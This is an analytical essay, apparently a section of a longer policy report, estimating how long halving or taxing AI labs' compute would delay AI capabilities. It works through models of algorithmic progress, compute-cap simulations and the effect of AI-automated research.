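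## How far does a delay in compute delay AI capabilities?

If compute grows fivefold a year, halving a lab's compute delays its largest training runs by about five months. It probably delays new capabilities by three to five months. The range reflects disagreement about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. If researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly with half the chips, those algorithms would make up part of the shortfall, and the delay would be closer to three months. If they need large experiments to find them, the lab would fall behind in algorithms too, and the delay would be closer to five.

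### If algorithms improve at their own pace

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If that requirement falls by two-thirds in a year, algorithms have become three times as efficient. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that efficiency had grown at about this rate in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still uses this rate. The measure also includes gains from better training data.

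Effective compute is compute multiplied by this efficiency, so it grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. A lab that loses half its compute loses half its effective compute, and needs

ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years

to make up the loss. After those three months its compute has grown by about 50 per cent and its algorithms have become about 30 per cent more efficient, which together double its effective compute. The lab still can't train a model of the size it had planned, but it can train a smaller one that is just as capable.

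The threefold rate is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and says his answer might vary from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, argues that progress is much slower. It estimates that, apart from the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

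| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute growth per year | Delay from halving compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6.5 times | 4.4 months |
| 2 times | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 2.1 months |
| 50 times | 250 times | 1.5 months |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. It now costs about $73 to train a model as good as GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests how that 600-fold saving might break down: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses, but they show how someone could believe that progress is rapid overall but slow in the algorithms themselves. An estimate of the delay from a tax should include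 better data, provided that labs could still produce it with fewer chips.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress apply better to developers who are catching up than to those at the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can save a great deal of compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one, but nobody can do that for a level of capability that no model has reached yet.

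### Improvements that need large training runs

Some measured algorithmic progress may really be growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design, and compared the compute each needed. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

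If labs had switched to transformers in 2018, discovered nothing else and kept building larger models, the usual method would still show algorithms improving every year, because each larger run would gain more from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help larger runs more, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

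Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much algorithms would have improved without larger runs. On Gundlach and colleagues' projections, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 operations. Holding runs at that size lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9 times a year. If algorithms improve at that slower rate regardless of compute, effective compute grows about 9.5 times a year, and halving compute causes a delay of 3.7 months.

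The true figure could be closer to five months, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, which labs can't discover again. But the projection extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out most gains from better data and post-training. Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute barely grew. Scale-dependent algorithms could hardly have caused that, so better data probably did.

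### If algorithms depend on experiments

The clearest model of the opposite view comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Let Y be METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), C the compute used for training, and A the efficiency of algorithms. The time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

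dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow steadily, this ratio settles down. When algorithms improve too fast, new ideas become harder to find and progress slows. When they improve too slowly, the growing experiments speed it up again. In the long run,

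growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a lab's research compute, so both grow at the same rate, g. Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1 per cent rise in effective compute. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. A constant tax lowers compute once instead of slowing its growth, so its modeled effect on the time horizon is different.

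Neither equation depends on the date, so if a tax delays a lab's compute path by 5.2 months, its algorithms and time horizon are eventually delayed by 5.2 months too. We can check this with λ/β = 0.68, at which algorithms improve threefold a year when compute grows fivefold. A lab with half the compute ends up with algorithms 1.6 times less efficient than they would have been, so its effective compute is 3.2 times smaller. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so the lab is ln 3.2 / ln 15 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, behind.

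When the tax takes effect, the lab is only about three months behind, because it still has the algorithms it found when it had more chips. The delay grows to five months as running fewer experiments slows the lab's progress on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such adjustments have a half-life of months.

The choice between the two views matters more if compute growth slows, as it may already be doing. The next table shows the delay from halving compute.

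| Compute growth without the tax | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year regardless | Algorithms depend entirely on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 4.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 1.49 times a year (flat budgets) | 5.6 months | 21 months |

### How good is the evidence for the model?

Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way, so differences between them come mostly from compute. If their model is right, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute on a logarithmic scale, at the same slope in both families.

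One shared slope between training compute and time horizon explained 91 per cent of the variation in 30 data points, or 95 per cent after adjusting for models that balanced size and data inefficiently. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 per cent. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, while Llama's were measured directly but less carefully than METR normally would.

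We can learn little about the five-month delay from this test. If effective compute arrives five months late, the time horizon does too, whatever the shape of F. The delay depends on the equation for algorithmic progress, which we can't test by comparing models that use the same algorithms. Historical data don't settle the question either, because compute and algorithms both improved steadily over the same years. Algorithms might have improved because more compute let labs run more experiments, or they might have improved anyway.

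Randomly assigning different amounts of compute to research teams would give better evidence, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. They say an earlier attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

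In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also account for the contribution of human researchers. Using estimates for OpenAI, they give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and experiments one-third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. A chip tax leaves the human researchers in place, so with the same estimates and compute growing fivefold a year, a one-time halving of compute causes a delay of about 4.5 months.

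The model also assumes that a lab cuts training and experiments by the same proportion. The lab might instead keep its largest run at full size and cut only experiments. If that run uses 10 of the lab's 100 units of research compute and the lab loses half of the total, experiments shrink from 90 units to 40. The model then implies no delay at first and a delay of about 2.5 months in the long run.

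That result is somewhat doubtful. The model's ideal split gives experiments less compute than training, but in 2024 OpenAI gave experiments roughly nine times as much as training. If the model were right, labs would already do better by moving compute from experiments to training. Either experiments are more valuable than the model assumes, or much of the compute counted as experiments goes to other things, such as generating data and training models that OpenAI never releases.

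### The forecast of a four-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues' best-known result is a delay much longer than five months. They used OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, which implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. In their model, the first AI system with a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, it arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend.

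These delays are long because slower growth adds to them every year, so more distant milestones slip further. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are even longer, and a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. A chip tax could cause delays like these only if its burden kept rising or it permanently slowed investment.

OpenAI's plans have since grown to the $856 billion by 2030 mentioned earlier, and Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts the growth in OpenAI's actual compute spending at threefold a year. If OpenAI can pay for the larger plan, its slowdown should be milder than the forecast assumed, and 2033 is probably too late by the model's own logic.

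### A tenfold cut in research compute

In 2026 a developer of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate its own development, used it to study a much larger cut. He or she compared two labs that have just reached the same capability. One keeps its research compute and staff constant from then on. The other loses 90 per cent of its research compute, then keeps its staff and remaining compute constant. The second lab progresses about 6 times more slowly, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8.

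The slowdown is less than tenfold because a tenth of the compute still supports more than a tenth of the research. The simulation uses an equation for algorithmic progress much like Whitfill and colleagues', so we can write the approximate slowdown with the same symbols:

10^((λ+β)/(1+β)).

If λ is 0.6, a tenth of the experiments produces a quarter of the research. The smaller lab also trains its models with less compute, so it needs better algorithms than the larger lab to reach the same capability, and better algorithms are harder to improve on. With β at 0.8, this raises the slowdown from 4-fold to 6-fold. (These values are illustrations, chosen to match the result.)

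This sixfold slowdown does not carry over to a tax, because neither lab's compute ever grows in the simulation. The smaller lab therefore never makes up its loss, and progress that would have taken two years takes twelve. If a tax cut a lab's compute tenfold but its compute then grew fivefold a year, the lab would be back at its original level after 17 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, it would then stay 17 months behind, however far ahead the milestone is.

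The sixfold figure is more useful when governments have capped compute, or when a burst of progress is so short that compute barely grows. By the same formula, halving compute makes progress about 1.7 times slower, so six months of progress would take about ten months.

In another run of the AI Futures Model, labs keep the compute they already have, but it stops growing at the start of 2027. With one set of parameters, an AI system that can take over an AI company's coding normally arrives in 2030 in the simulation, and superintelligence follows 16 months later. Without growth in compute, that system arrives in 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years.

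The length of the delay depends heavily on when compute growth stops. If it stops at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because labs have two more years of chips by the time growth stops, enough to bring them most of the way to an automated coder. Progress continues in both scenarios because human and AI researchers keep finding improvements, although about 70 per cent of the current growth in research effort comes from experimental compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' simpler model, progress would eventually slow to zero.

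No plausible chip tax would stop growth in 2027, since it would have to multiply the price of compute fivefold every year.

### What if AI systems do the research?

AI systems already do much of the work at AI companies. In August 2026, they completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If this share keeps rising, compute could limit progress either more or less than it does now.

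The link between compute and capabilities could become tighter because AI systems that do research run on chips. A tax reduces the number of these AI researchers that a lab can run, though it doesn't directly reduce the number of human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the supply of AI research labour as physical compute multiplied by how efficiently AI systems use it. Labs already devote much more compute to such work than they used to. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

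The number of experiments a lab can run may matter even more than its number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach that level and need as much compute to run as today's systems. Half of that would still be far more than the few thousand people such companies employ. With so many researchers, a lab would have more ideas than it could test, so losing half its experiments would slow progress more than losing half its researchers. The AI Futures Model similarly caps the gain in research effort from extra coding labour alone at 15-fold. In that model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about 5-fold if it comes two years before the automated coder arrives, and about 6-fold if it comes later.

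Compute could instead limit progress less if automated AI researchers improved algorithms fast enough to speed up their own work. Chan and colleagues use r to measure the return to research after full automation. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

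If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and automation made this ten times as fast, halving a lab's compute would delay it by about three weeks. This assumes that having less compute wouldn't slow the lab's algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out such an acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do. Very small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, and AI researchers might get better at making such predictions.

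Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the acceleration has begun. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They find that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI over a period in which its models rose by about 16 points, or 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because it relies on the engineers' own impressions, but they expect the figure to rise.

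There is also some direct evidence that AI agents run into limits when they do AI research. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but they largely stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing. One task can't settle the question, and newer agents may do better. Still, for a tax that began in the next year or two, the evidence favours compute as the tighter limit and a delay nearer five months than three for each halving.

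Even a rapid acceleration in AI progress wouldn't remove the delay that came before it. If the acceleration starts at a certain level of capability, and the tax makes labs reach that level four months late, the acceleration and everything after it also start four months late.

### Would dearer chips make algorithms more efficient?

A lab that pays more for compute has more reason to use it efficiently. If a tax led researchers to find better algorithms than they otherwise would have, capabilities would be delayed less than any of these calculations suggest.

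Chinese labs are the usual example, because American export controls have kept them from buying many of the best chips. DeepSeek's V3 model uses a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* first gave a rough estimate of 2x for the saving from such designs, then raised it to 3x because of refinements in DeepSeek's version. DeepSeek also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

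If the shortage of chips caused the whole difference between 2 and 3, a lab that lost half its compute would recover half of the loss, since 1.5 times 50 per cent is 75 per cent. If algorithms otherwise improved threefold a year regardless of compute, the lab's delay would fall from about 3 months to 1.3.

That assumption is generous, because DeepSeek might have found some of these refinements even with plenty of chips, and it was following labs that had already shown what was possible. It also published its methods, so labs with more chips could use them too. New ideas reduce the delay a tax causes in capabilities only to the extent that nobody would have found them without the tax.

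Cunningham and colleagues give a better theoretical reason to expect such ideas. They suggest that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms that work best in huge training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. Under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academics already do to some extent.

A constant tax would give labs only a weak reason to change direction in this way. Their compute would still grow quickly, so algorithms that work best at large scale would still be worth developing. Labs were also short of chips throughout 2026, so they already had a strong reason to use them efficiently. A cap on compute, or a tax that rose every year, would give labs a much stronger reason to change direction.

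Some efficiency gains also have a limit. For example, better software can keep chips busier, but only up to 100 per cent of the time. To cancel a halving of compute entirely, researchers would have to double efficiency on top of the gains they would have made anyway, and do so with fewer experiments. At the threefold rate, that extra doubling amounts to almost eight months of progress.

If a later government repealed the tax, labs would keep any extra algorithmic efficiency they had gained because of it. Chips would also be cheaper again, so capabilities could briefly advance faster than if the tax had never existed.
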